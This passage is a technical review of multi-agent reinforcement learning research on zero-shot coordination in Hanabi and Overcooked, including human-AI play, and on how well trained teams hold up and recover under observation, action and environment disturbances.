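*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a small example in which two players each choose between two levers in two rounds, seeing each other's first choice before the second. In the first round, they can only choose at random. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Both rules treat the levers alike, and both are optimal under Other-Play. But if one player repeats and the other switches after a match, they will always choose different levers in the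 second round.

The designer also has to know the symmetries in advance. This is easy in Hanabi, but Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them for a given game is computationally hard. Designers can also easily miss some. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) used a version of Overcooked in which only one cook sees the recipe. An earlier study had shuffled the ingredients and got a cross-play score of 47. Benintendi and colleagues shuffled the same ingredients but also centred each agent's view on itself, and got 116.8. With the original view, the agents had also formed conventions based on fixed positions in the kitchen.

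One fix is to learn the symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) searches for transformations that preserve the return of good policies, including some that are not simple relabellings. Hanabi agents trained with 11 learned transformations averaged 23.59 when one of these was applied to the partner's policy. However, this is a score on their training objective, not a cross-play score. Forkel and colleagues add that the learned symmetries are only approximate and that the search may not find all of them.

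Cui and colleagues use k-level reasoning, which does not rely on symmetries. A level-1 agent learns to play with a random partner, a level-2 agent with the level-1 agent, and so on. Hu and colleagues tried this in 2020 and got cross-play scores below 3 in the first five levels. Cui and colleagues train all the levels at the same time and report competitive results.

### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, remove private meanings by changing what an agent assumes about the past. The agent interprets its partner's earlier actions as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen them, but expects everyone to follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. The value of action $a$ after history $h^i$ is

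$$Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid h^i)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim B_{\pi_0}(h^i)}\big[\text{return from taking } a \text{ in } \tau \text{, then following } \pi_1\big],$$

where $B_{\pi_0}(h^i)$ is the agent's belief about the full course of the game so far, including the cards it can't see. The new policy chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$ for a small temperature $T$.

Let $\pi_0$ be completely random. A random player hints at green cards whether or not they are worth playing, so a level-1 agent can infer from a green hint only that the card is green. The agent can still give useful hints, because its partner will act sensibly on true information. A level-2 agent assumes that a level-1 player made the earlier moves, so it can infer that a hinted card is probably useful. Each further level adds one more step of this reasoning.

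During training, a separate network predicts the agent's hidden cards as if $\pi_0$ had made the earlier moves. The algorithm gives the agent this predicted hand, simulates the agent's action and the partner's reply, and trains the agent on the simulated result.

Each choice of $\pi_0$ and $T$ determines a single $\pi_1$, so separate runs should arrive at the same policy. The rank bot relies on hints about rank, the colour bot relies on hints about colour, and the clone bot imitates human games from an online platform. The averages below are over five runs of each method.

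| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With rank bot | With colour bot | With clone bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents are the 12 from the 2020 experiments and use different networks. At level 1, players can score almost 21 without any conventions. By level 4, the agents match Other-Play in self-play and beat it by two points in cross-play.

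The uniqueness result holds only for games in which players take turns. If two players choose at the same moment and the game then ends, there are no past actions to reinterpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest having the players choose in turn, with the first choice hidden from the second player. The resulting policy is unique but can still be poor. In the lever game, the second player would assume that the first had pulled a lever at random, and so would expect 0.09 from the 0.9 lever and 0.1 from each of the other nine. It would then choose among those nine at random. The first player could do no better than to choose among them too, and they would earn 1/9 on average.

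### Raising the entropy coefficient

Forkel and colleagues' approach, described earlier, raises the entropy coefficient until separate runs agree. It is much simpler and works even better in Hanabi. They trained agents with independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent's value function uses only that agent's own history. After training, the agents always took their most likely action.

| Players | Entropy coefficient | Self-play | Cross-play |
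|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

Forkel and colleagues trained four teams for each table row with up to four players and five teams for each row with five. A network that processes public and private information separately raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59. For two players, the best earlier result was 24.30, from a variant of off-belief learning. Forkel and colleagues chose the coefficient of 0.05 in a first set of runs and then trained new teams for the table, so selecting lucky runs did not inflate the two-player score.

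The size of the two-player gain is uncertain. In a second experiment with the same coefficient of 0.01, and apparently the same other settings, the cross-play score was 22.78 instead of 15.45. Raising the coefficient therefore added either 9 points or less than 2, depending on the baseline. With three or more players, the gain is far too large for a baseline difference of this size to matter.

The second experiment also shows that the entropy coefficient is not enough by itself. PPO has another setting, $\lambda_{GAE}$, which determines how far the advantage estimates rely on the learned value function instead of the rewards that followed. Lower values mean more reliance on the value function, whose errors can push different runs towards different conventions. With two players and an entropy coefficient of 0.05, the scores were:

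| $\lambda_{GAE}$ | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.8 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.9 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 0.95 | 24.31 | 24.23 |
| 1.0 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

A designer who looked only at self-play would choose 0.8, but agents trained with that value often fail with partners from separate training runs. At 1.0, the agents are perfectly compatible but play badly. Networks without memory also need a much higher entropy coefficient than networks with memory.

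### Where more entropy doesn't help

A high entropy coefficient makes every partner unreliable during training, so agents learn to avoid actions that depend on a partner playing well. Forkel and colleagues show this with a game adapted from the off-belief learning paper. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob guesses which it is, for a reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can send an arbitrary on-or-off signal, give up some reward to show Bob the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. Partners who haven't trained together can't rely on the signal, so Alice should show the animal as long as doing so reduces the reward by less than 9.

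If showing the animal reduces the reward by 3, agents with a coefficient between 8.1 and 8.5 learn to do it and earn 7. If it reduces the reward by 8, showing the animal would still earn 2, but Bob's random errors during training make it look worse than ending the game. Any coefficient high enough to stop the agents from using arbitrary signals also leads Alice to end the game.

The method also fails in the lever game. With a partner that pulls all ten levers about equally often, pulling the 0.9 lever earns about 0.09 on average, and pulling any other lever earns about 0.1. Above the entropy threshold, the agents therefore pull the 0.9 lever least often, and their most likely action is one of the other nine. Forkel and colleagues give a three-action example with the same structure, in which the agents earn 1.5 instead of the 2 they could earn with Other-Play.

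Off-belief learning and high-entropy training both beat Other-Play in Hanabi but lose to it in the lever game. This is probably because hints in Hanabi carry true information, which separately trained partners can use to coordinate without having to choose between identical options.

Benintendi and colleagues tested high entropy outside Hanabi, though two of them also worked on Forkel and colleagues' paper, so this isn't a fully independent check. In their Card Alignment Game, two agents have to pick the same card out of five. Over 48 runs per method, ordinary IPPO was perfect in self-play but at chance in cross-play. No entropy coefficient raised cross-play above chance, even at values up to 100,000, and Other-Play was at chance in both self-play and cross-play. These agents can't beat chance in cross-play because the five cards are equivalent and the agents get no information about each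 other's choices. Benintendi and colleagues' own method, MATE, scored 0.82 in cross-play, but it shows each agent where its partner's network is directing its attention, which amounts to a communication channel.

They also trained 12 agents per method in two larger games. In level-based foraging, more entropy improved both self-play and cross-play but never fully closed the gap between them. In the Overcooked kitchen with the hidden recipe, more entropy raised cross-play from 104.2 to 125.3, with standard errors of 17.8 and 14.4, so the gain could be due to chance. They also picked the entropy coefficient with the highest cross-play score and reported that score, which tends to overstate the method's performance.

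### Other code, other algorithms and people

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses "zero-shot coordination" to mean playing with partners trained by the same algorithm. Ad-hoc teamplay also includes people and partners trained by other algorithms. Nearly all the cross-play scores above come from a test easier than either, in which the partners share the same code and differ mainly in their random seeds.

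Sharing code may not matter much, at least for Other-Play. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for the cooperative game Yokai, varying details such as the networks, learning-rate schedules and discount factors, and trained each eight times. They dropped 11 versions that played badly even in self-play. Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. However, one team wrote all the versions, and those written by independent teams might differ more. The result also may not apply to high-entropy training, because $\lambda_{GAE}$ strongly affects that method in Hanabi.

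Partners from other algorithms are harder to play with. Other-Play agents averaged 21.77 with one another but 4.05 with the colour bot, which was also trained with Other-Play but got an extra reward for colour hints early in training. Exchanging colour hints for rank hints isn't a symmetry of Hanabi, so Other-Play can't prepare an agent for a partner that uses the other kind. Other-Play's high score with the rank bot is little evidence that it handles partners from other algorithms, because that bot is one of the five Other-Play agents. Off-belief agents did much better with the colour bot, but at level 4 they scored only 14.46 with the rank bot, less than at level 2.

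*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) paired agents trained with several algorithms, using three runs of each. The paper's agent, R3D2, was trained by ordinary self-play and did as well with partners from other runs as with partners from its own. It also cooperated better with agents from different algorithms, including off-belief learning, than the other methods did. This suggests that self-play doesn't always produce incompatible conventions, and that how an agent represents the game may also matter.

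Only one of these studies directly tested agents with people, and it was small. In 2020, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of the Other-Play games and 85% of the self-play games, but kept their points when this happened. On the same decks, Other-Play did better 15 times, worse three times and equally well twice. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their seeds, so a good cross-play score did not mean that it could play well with people.

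Bots that imitate people allow larger tests, but a weak bot limits any partner's score. In three-player Hanabi, such bots scored only 17.46 with each other. The best off-belief agents scored 14.09 with them, and Other-Play agents scored 12.18.

Dizdarević and colleagues built stronger bots to stand in for human players from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player human games. They trained networks to predict the human moves, then improved them with IPPO and a KL penalty for departing from the human style. Researchers can test an agent in 1,000 games with these bots through an online service but can't download the bots, which makes it harder to train against the test. All the human games follow the H-Group conventions, a large collection of techniques that regular players learn and combine. The human players are therefore strangers to the agent but share many conventions with one another.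 They averaged 23.37 points in the two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released.

The first methods tested this way included off-belief learning, methods that use human data, a population-based method of the kind developed for Overcooked, and one built on the language model DeepSeek-R1. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods still have significant difficulty playing with people in games like Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues' high-entropy agents came later, and their paper reports no games with people or human stand-ins. The agents' cross-play score of 24.45 means that separate runs learn nearly the same conventions, but people may use different ones.

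## Human and other unfamiliar partners in Overcooked

Two cooks in Overcooked can have incompatible habits even if they exchange no signals, such as when one walks round the kitchen clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the research version of the game to test agents with human partners in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They point out that an opponent's mistake in a competitive game can only help an agent that has planned for the worst, whereas a partner's mistake hurts both players when they share a reward. For example, an agent that chooses a plan that earns 8 points with a perfect partner may get 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

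The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup on a plate and serve it for 20 points. Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, which later studies also use:

- **Cramped Room** is so small that the cooks easily block each other.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** puts each cook closer to different parts of the job.
- **Coordination Ring** is a narrow loop, so the cooks have to walk round it in the same direction.
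- **Forced Coordination** separates the cooks, and neither can finish a soup alone.
- **Counter Circuit** is a longer loop, where passing onions across the counter is faster than carrying them round.

### Self-play agents with people

Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 games between people in each kitchen. They split the games in half and trained a network on each half to predict what a person would do next, a method called behavioural cloning. One network served as a training partner, and the other, called the "human proxy", stood in for people in tests.

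Agents trained by self-play did extremely well with copies of themselves, but with the human proxy they struggled to match an agent that imitated people. Training three agents together didn't solve the problem. An agent trained with a model cloned from human play did much better.

The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the cloned human earned more than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as much as the better one in the other two. Its overall advantage over self-play was significant (p = 0.01). The researchers excluded 41 games from this analysis, many because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06). This second result is also relevant because people who get in the way are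 unfamiliar partners too.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, it kept colliding with people until they gave way. People could learn to work around these habits, which may be why the differences were smaller than with the proxy.

A cloned human behaves less predictably than a self-play partner, but Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that this variety, rather than the human data, explained the agent's results.

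### Fictitious Co-Play

Later work suggests that variety can be enough. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained agents with a method called Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, and save three versions of each: untrained, half as good as the final agent, and fully trained.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to earn as much as possible with partners drawn from them at random.

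Partners from separate runs follow different conventions, and the saved versions from each run vary in skill. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them.

Strouse and colleagues tested which kind of variety mattered. The scores below are average numbers of soups delivered per game in a version of the same five kitchens:

| Training partners | With human proxy | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
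|---|---|---|---|
| All three versions (FCP) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, four network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three versions, four network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Including unskilled partners helped even when there were fewer partners in total. In a separate test, an agent trained with 12 partners (three versions from each of four training runs) delivered 8.4 soups with the human proxy, while the agent trained with 32 skilled partners delivered 4.7. Adding more runs helped up to about 32, and 128 runs raised the score only to 10.8.

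In the human study, 114 people played 20 one-minute games each. Teams with the FCP agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a model cloned from human play. People also preferred the FCP agent, though their preference for it over the agent trained with the human model was barely significant (p = 0.047). The human model was built from only half of the five games recorded per kitchen, so the study doesn't show that FCP would beat training with a good human model.

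### Two measures of a population's diversity

FCP relies on chance to produce different partners, and Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game may need an unrealistically large population. Other methods therefore reward the partners for differing from one another.

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, propose MEP, which rewards the entropy of the population's average policy:

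$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\pi_i(a\mid s),\qquad \text{bonus}=\alpha H(\bar\pi).$$

In practice, each member receives $r_t-\alpha\ln\bar\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, so it earns more for actions that the population as a whole rarely takes.

The other measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of each member from the average policy. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) adds it to the reward in this form:

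$$\text{JSD}=\frac1n\sum_i D_{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\bar\pi)=H(\bar\pi)-\frac1n\sum_i H(\pi_i).$$

This is the mutual information between a member's identity and its action when member $i$ is picked uniformly at random, because then $p(a\mid i)=\pi_i(a)$ and $p(a)=\bar\pi(a)$. Training here maximises this quantity, whereas MIR3 penalises mutual information.

Suppose the population has two members, and each trains with a copy of itself in a kitchen where a pair earns 1 if both cooks walk the same way and 0 if they don't:

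| Population | Task reward | Entropy of average policy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always clockwise, one always anticlockwise | 1 | $\ln2$ | $\ln2$ |
| Both choose at random | 0.5 | $\ln2$ | 0 |
| Both always clockwise | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy bonus rewards variety in the population's actions, whether it comes from differences between members or from randomness within each one, so two specialists receive the same bonus as two identical cooks who choose at random. The divergence bonus rewards only differences between members.

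An agent that trains with specialists can learn to watch and follow them, because it can predict from a specialist's first move which way the specialist will keep walking. If a partner instead chooses a new direction at random at every step, the agent can't use its past moves to predict the next one.

In this example, MEP would still score the specialists higher, because they earn more task reward. It scores random members equally only when randomness doesn't reduce that reward. But a large $\alpha$ can still make the members more random. In Counter Circuit, Zhao and colleagues measured a population entropy of 0.988 without the bonus and 1.791 with the largest weights they tried. The maximum for six actions is $\ln6\approx1.792$. Five members that each always took a single action in a given state could reach at most $\ln5\approx1.609$, so these members must have acted partly at random. Members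 whose average policy is almost uniform probably can't make much soup.

### Training with a diverse population

After building the population, MEP trains a new agent with its members, as FCP does, but chooses difficult partners more often. It ranks the partners by how little reward the agent earns with them. With three partners and the simplest weighting, the agent plays half its games with the hardest partner, a third with the next and a sixth with the easiest. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agent's reward with a given person, provided that some partner in the population plays almost like that person.

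With a human proxy, MEP scored higher than self-play, FCP and TrajeDi in all five kitchens. Removing either the entropy bonus or the preference for difficult partners lowered its scores. With real people, MEP did best on average and about as well as two people playing together. However, Zhao and colleagues built FCP's population from ten agents, although Strouse and colleagues had found that scores kept improving up to about 32 agents. They also reused Carroll and colleagues' human results for self-play instead of running new games.

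TrajeDi, from Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, applies the Jensen–Shannon divergence to whole games instead of single actions. It trains the population together with the agent that has to play with all its members, called the best response (BR). As *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) writes it, the objective is

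$$J(\text{BR})+\alpha\,\text{JSD}_\gamma(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)+\sum_i\big[J(\text{BR},\pi_i)+J(\pi_i)\big].$$

The agents are trained to score well in self-play and with the best response, while their games differ as much as possible. In Hanabi, Lupu and colleagues started from Other-Play agents, which already had a cross-play score of 23.65. A best response to a pool of them scored 23.66, and adding the diversity term raised this to 24.09. In this case, training with a population helped only when its members were also trained to play differently from each other.

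Zhao and colleagues argue that TrajeDi's gradient estimates can have unbounded variance because they multiply probability ratios over a whole game. MEP avoids this problem because its bonus depends on one action at a time.

### Useless differences and bad partners

A population can be diverse in ways that don't help. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) argues that statistical measures of diversity ignore the task. Cooks can take many slightly different routes to do the same job, and a divergence bonus rewards these differences too. In a game without randomness, two deterministic policies whose trajectories differ in a single step already have the maximum trajectory divergence of $\ln2$. TrajeDi's discount $\gamma$ adjusts how sensitive the measure is, but it doesn't distinguish a new convention from a slightly different route.

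One response is to measure diversity by the states that agents reach. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) rewards populations in which the acting member can be identified from the state. Another is to measure diversity by reward. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, looks for agents that score well when paired with themselves but badly when paired with one another, since this indicates incompatible conventions.

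But an agent can also lower the cross-play score by sabotaging its partners. It might detect that its partner isn't a copy of itself and stop working, without creating a new convention. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) explains that CoMeDi adds a "mixed-play" regulariser to prevent this.

Incompetent partners are less clearly a problem. FCP's untrained partners hardly cooperate, yet including weaker versions of its partners in training more than doubled its score with the human proxy. Favoring difficult partners could still be a problem if many training games go to partners with whom no agent can score well.

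### State blocking

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied partners by giving them places to avoid. In the simplest version, a partner's reward becomes

$$\tilde r_t=r_t-\alpha\,\mathbf 1[s_{t+1}\in\tilde S],$$

where $\tilde S$ is a small set of blocked states and the last factor is 1 when the partner enters one of them. A cook that has to avoid one part of the ring may learn to walk the other way. It still earns the ordinary reward for soup, so it has a reason to find another way of doing the job instead of acting randomly or sabotaging its partner. The experiments use a smoother penalty that grows as the cook approaches a blocked state.

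Training alternates between two policies. The first observes which states are blocked and learns to work around them. The second, which Kang and colleagues use in all tests, plays in the normal kitchen without this information. Its partners are copies of itself or agents that follow the first policy.

Blocking a state that every recipe needs, such as picking up a plate, would produce a useless partner. The algorithm therefore estimates $\Delta V$, the amount by which blocking a state reduces the team's value, and blocks that state with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\Delta V}$. During training, $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1, so by the end a state whose $\Delta V$ is 3 higher than another's is only about 5% as likely to be blocked. In Counter Circuit, choosing states uniformly instead lowered the cross-play score from 168 to 119. Removing the partners with blocked states lowered it to 38.

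Kang and colleagues trained ten agents per method. The E3T agents in the table trained with partners that acted randomly 30% of the time. Each cell gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score.

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with independent PPO | 158 / 32 | 287 / 41 | 253 / 187 | 200 / 10 |
| E3T | 121 / 38 | 181 / 98 | 234 / 165 | 176 / 105 |
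| FCP | 103 / 107 | 159 / 166 | 224 / 227 | 128 / 140 |
| MEP | 87 / 83 | 142 / 143 | 203 / 205 | 38 / 43 |
| Cross-environment training | 82 / 52 | 203 / 175 | 221 / 219 | 112 / 81 |
| State blocking | 246 / 168 | 333 / 316 | 257 / 256 | 193 / 160 |

State blocking has the highest cross-play score in every column. FCP has a smaller gap between self-play and cross-play in Counter Circuit, but only because both its scores are low. E3T's results suggest that random errors in the partner are a poor substitute for different conventions, especially in Counter Circuit. In Asymmetric Advantages, the fifth kitchen, ordinary self-play agents scored 500 in self-play and 499 in cross-play, so that kitchen is a weak test of compatibility between trained agents.

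State blocking also did best with partners trained by other methods. In a separate task, four agents had to reach four different goals, which they could divide among themselves in 24 ways. State blocking had a cross-play score of 957 on this task, compared with 236 for FCP and 77 for ordinary self-play.

The baselines may be weaker than they could be. Kang and colleagues trained FCP for 30 million steps with 30 partners, while Strouse and colleagues used a billion steps per agent and 96 partners. MEP also scores below FCP here, although Zhao and colleagues found the opposite. Kang and colleagues also chose the penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, using the same kind of tests that they report. These choices probably favour state blocking, but they seem unlikely to explain its large lead in Coordination Ring.

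### Training across many kitchens

Most of these agents train and play in the same kitchen, so they can memorise routines for it. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent on arbitrary kitchens, which they thought might lead self-play to produce more general ways of cooperating.

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), agents train only by self-play, but the kitchen keeps changing, so a habit such as "always use the top pot" stops working when the pots move. The paper reports that these agents cooperate with new partners in kitchens they have never seen, and also with people, which challenges the view that self-play is inadequate for such tasks.

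In Kang and colleagues' comparison, cross-environment training scored higher in cross-play than ordinary self-play in all four kitchens, but lower than FCP in three of them, despite training for three billion steps. The comparison may understate what the method can do, because Kang and colleagues list only five environments for it, based on the standard kitchens, and because learning several kitchens is harder than specialising in one. Unlike cross-environment training, state blocking gives no particular reason to expect good play in a new kitchen.

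The standard kitchens are also limited to one recipe, so an agent has to work out where its partner is going but never what the partner is cooking, according to *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026). That paper uses a version of Counter Circuit with onions, tomatoes and three recipes. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) included a kitchen with two possible dishes in its study with 40 people.

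### How far the human proxies can be trusted

The human proxies in Overcooked imitate people poorly. Carroll and colleagues found that their models sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, so the researchers added a rule that makes a stuck model take a random action. The models also played well below the average human level in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Before training, the researchers removed recordings of pairs who scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, so the proxies had no examples of the weakest teams.

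*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how players divided the cooking and deliveries in recorded human games and in games played by models imitating humans. The models didn't cover the full range of human behaviour in the three kitchens examined. An agent could therefore do well with such a model and still fail with people whose habits the model lacks.

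*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* uses a generative model of partners that can produce many styles of play. The model can be built from simulated agents and adjusted with a small amount of human data.

Tests with people are therefore the better evidence. In one, each of 40 participants played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven methods in each of five kitchens, without knowing which method they were playing with. State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens, had the fewest collisions per soup, and received the highest ratings for teamwork. However, the agents had trained in these kitchens, and the games were too short to show how well the agents would work with a partner over a longer period.

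### Unfamiliar partners and false observations

The main experiments by Carroll, Strouse, Zhao, Kang and their colleagues change the partner but keep the agent's observations accurate. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* comes closer to combining unfamiliar partners with corrupted observations, because its cooks lose sight of each other when they are on opposite sides of the counter, but the cooks' information is incomplete rather than false.

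Perturbed observations and unseen partners could be harder to handle together than separately. If an attacker falsified the partner's position, an agent that had learned to follow its partner might adapt to a convention that the partner wasn't using. An agent that always walked clockwise would not make this mistake, but it would do badly with half its partners.

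## Does robustness to one disturbance carry over to others? A study of 82,620 experiments

A defence against one attack may or may not help against another. In the tests of IBAL, training on gradient attacks raised QMIX's win rate by 23 points against gradient attacks, by 21 against Wolfpack and by only 3 against ROMANCE's evolved attackers. Li and colleagues looked for a general pattern in a 2025 NeurIPS study. They compared how trained teams perform under 13 disturbances, using about 230,000 hours of computing, or 26 years on a single graphics card.

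### Eighteen tasks and thirteen disturbances

The tasks come from four environments:

| Environment | Tasks | What the agents control | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DexHand | 6 | Two robot hands that push, stack, turn or throw objects | About 80 |
| Quads | 6 | Small drones that fly to their goals without colliding | About 1,600 |
| Traffic | 3 | Traffic lights on a five-by-five grid, or cars following a leader | About 1,000 |
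| Voltage | 3 | 6, 22 or 38 solar inverters that keep a power grid's voltage within limits | About 200 |

All four environments are simulators, although Li and colleagues call them real-world. The hands and drones model real hardware, the power grids come from public data, and the traffic-light grid is synthetic.

The researchers trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO that gives each agent its own policy. They varied 15 hyperparameters, the settings a designer chooses before training, such as the learning rate or network size. They changed one setting at a time from a default, which made 34 versions by their count.

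Of the 13 disturbances, six affect observations, six affect actions and one changes the environment. The observation and action disturbances are random, greedy or learned, and each type is applied either to one agent or to all of them. For the environment disturbance, Li and colleagues played 50 games with randomly drawn conditions and kept the worst result.

Several of these conditions change how the simulator scores the agents, so a team can score worse without behaving any differently. In the Voltage tasks, the upper limit varies between 0.705 and 1.305 and the lower limit between 0.65 and 1.25. If the two are drawn independently, the lower limit is above the upper one about 41% of the time, leaving no acceptable voltage. The worst of 50 games would almost certainly be one of these games.

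Each team has 27 scores: one without a disturbance, 13 during the disturbances and 13 after them. With five random seeds, the total is

$$5\times27\times18\times34=82{,}620.$$

The 82,620 experiments are therefore evaluations, and the number of trained teams is closer to 3,000. The product has no factor for the three algorithms, and the paper doesn't explain how they fit into it.

### Holding up and recovering

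Robustness here is the team's return while the disturbance lasts. Resilience is its return afterwards, starting from the state $s_u$ that the disturbance $u$ has left behind at time $t_u$:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{u}\,\mathbb E_{s_u}\Big[\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge t_u}\gamma^t r_t\ \Big|\ s_{t_u}=s_u\Big]\Big].$$

In one drone experiment, small errors in their readings made two drones drift around their goals without settling. Once the readings were accurate again, both drones reached their goals, so the team was resilient but not robust.

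In the other, the drones reached a shared goal despite extra and larger obstacles. But when they restarted close to the goal, without the extra obstacles, one of them accelerated too hard and overshot, and neither could hold its position afterwards. They had learned to approach from farther away. This team was robust but not resilient. (The paper's appendix gives each case the other's heading.)

A weakness of the resilience score is that each team restarts from the state its own behaviour has led to, so two teams can face recovery problems of very different difficulty after the same disturbance. Starting every team from the same set of damaged states would make the scores easier to compare.

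### When good cooperation predicts robustness

Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between the teams' undisturbed scores and their scores under each disturbance. They first rescaled the scores within each task so that tasks with large rewards didn't dominate.

Teams that cooperated well without disturbances were also the most robust when the disturbance was mild. This correlation weakened roughly linearly as disturbances reduced performance more ($r=0.85$ for robustness and $r=0.76$ for resilience, both $p<0.001$). Under changes to the environment, cooperation had a correlation above 0.88 with robustness and above 0.95 with resilience.

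Part of this result follows from the definition. Robustness here means a team's total return under a disturbance, not the share of its undisturbed return that the team keeps, so a disturbance with almost no effect must give a correlation near 1. Suppose three teams score 100, 80 and 20 undisturbed. If a mild disturbance lowers these scores to 98, 79 and 20, the correlation between the two sets of scores is practically 1, but we have learned nothing about robustness. If a severe disturbance lowers them to 10, 40 and 15, the correlation is 0.12.

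Failed training runs probably raise the correlation too. Some settings, such as a learning rate ten times the default, can stop a team from learning the task, and a team that can't do the task scores badly with or without a disturbance.

The practical advice still seems reasonable. If the expected disturbances are small, a designer can get most of the available robustness by making the team good at its task. Severe disturbances need separate tests, because the team that performs best without disturbances may not perform best under severe ones.

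### Transfer between types of disturbance

The study's central claim is that robustness doesn't carry over between disturbances to observations, actions and the environment, or between disturbing one agent and disturbing all of them. For each pair of disturbances, Li and colleagues measured how closely teams' performance under one correlated with their performance under the other. Correlations were lower between different types of disturbance than within a type, with $F(2,153)=9.53$ for robustness and $F(2,153)=14.51$ for resilience (both $p<0.001$). The corresponding effect for one agent versus all agents was weaker, with $F(1,142)=4.36$ for robustness and $F(1,142)=7.00$ for resilience (both $p<0.05$).

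These tests appear to count each correlation twice. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, but the test on types has 156 data points, as if the correlation of A with B were a separate observation from that of B with A. Counting each pair once would reduce the $F$ values for types to about 4.7 and 7.1, which are still significant ($p\approx0.01$ and $0.0015$). The values for one agent against all agents would fall to about 2.1 and 3.5, which are not significant at the 5% level ($p\approx0.15$ and $0.07$).

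Li and colleagues also describe the different types as "uncorrelated", which is stronger than their test supports. A lower correlation can still be well above zero. For example, if cooperation had a correlation of 0.88 with robustness to environment changes and 0.8 with robustness to false observations, the two kinds of robustness would have a correlation of at least 0.42 with each other.

Another problem with comparing one agent to all agents is that the size of the disturbance also changes. The limit is 0.1 when all agents are disturbed and 0.2 when only one is, and according to the appendix, the learned action attack takes over a single agent completely. One agent is also half the team in DexHand but one of 38 in the largest power grid.

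The teams in these correlations had no training against disturbances. They differ in settings such as learning rate and network size, and some happen to be more robust than others. The correlations therefore show whether teams that happen to be robust to noise in their actions also tend to be robust to noise in their observations, but not whether a defence against one would help against the other.

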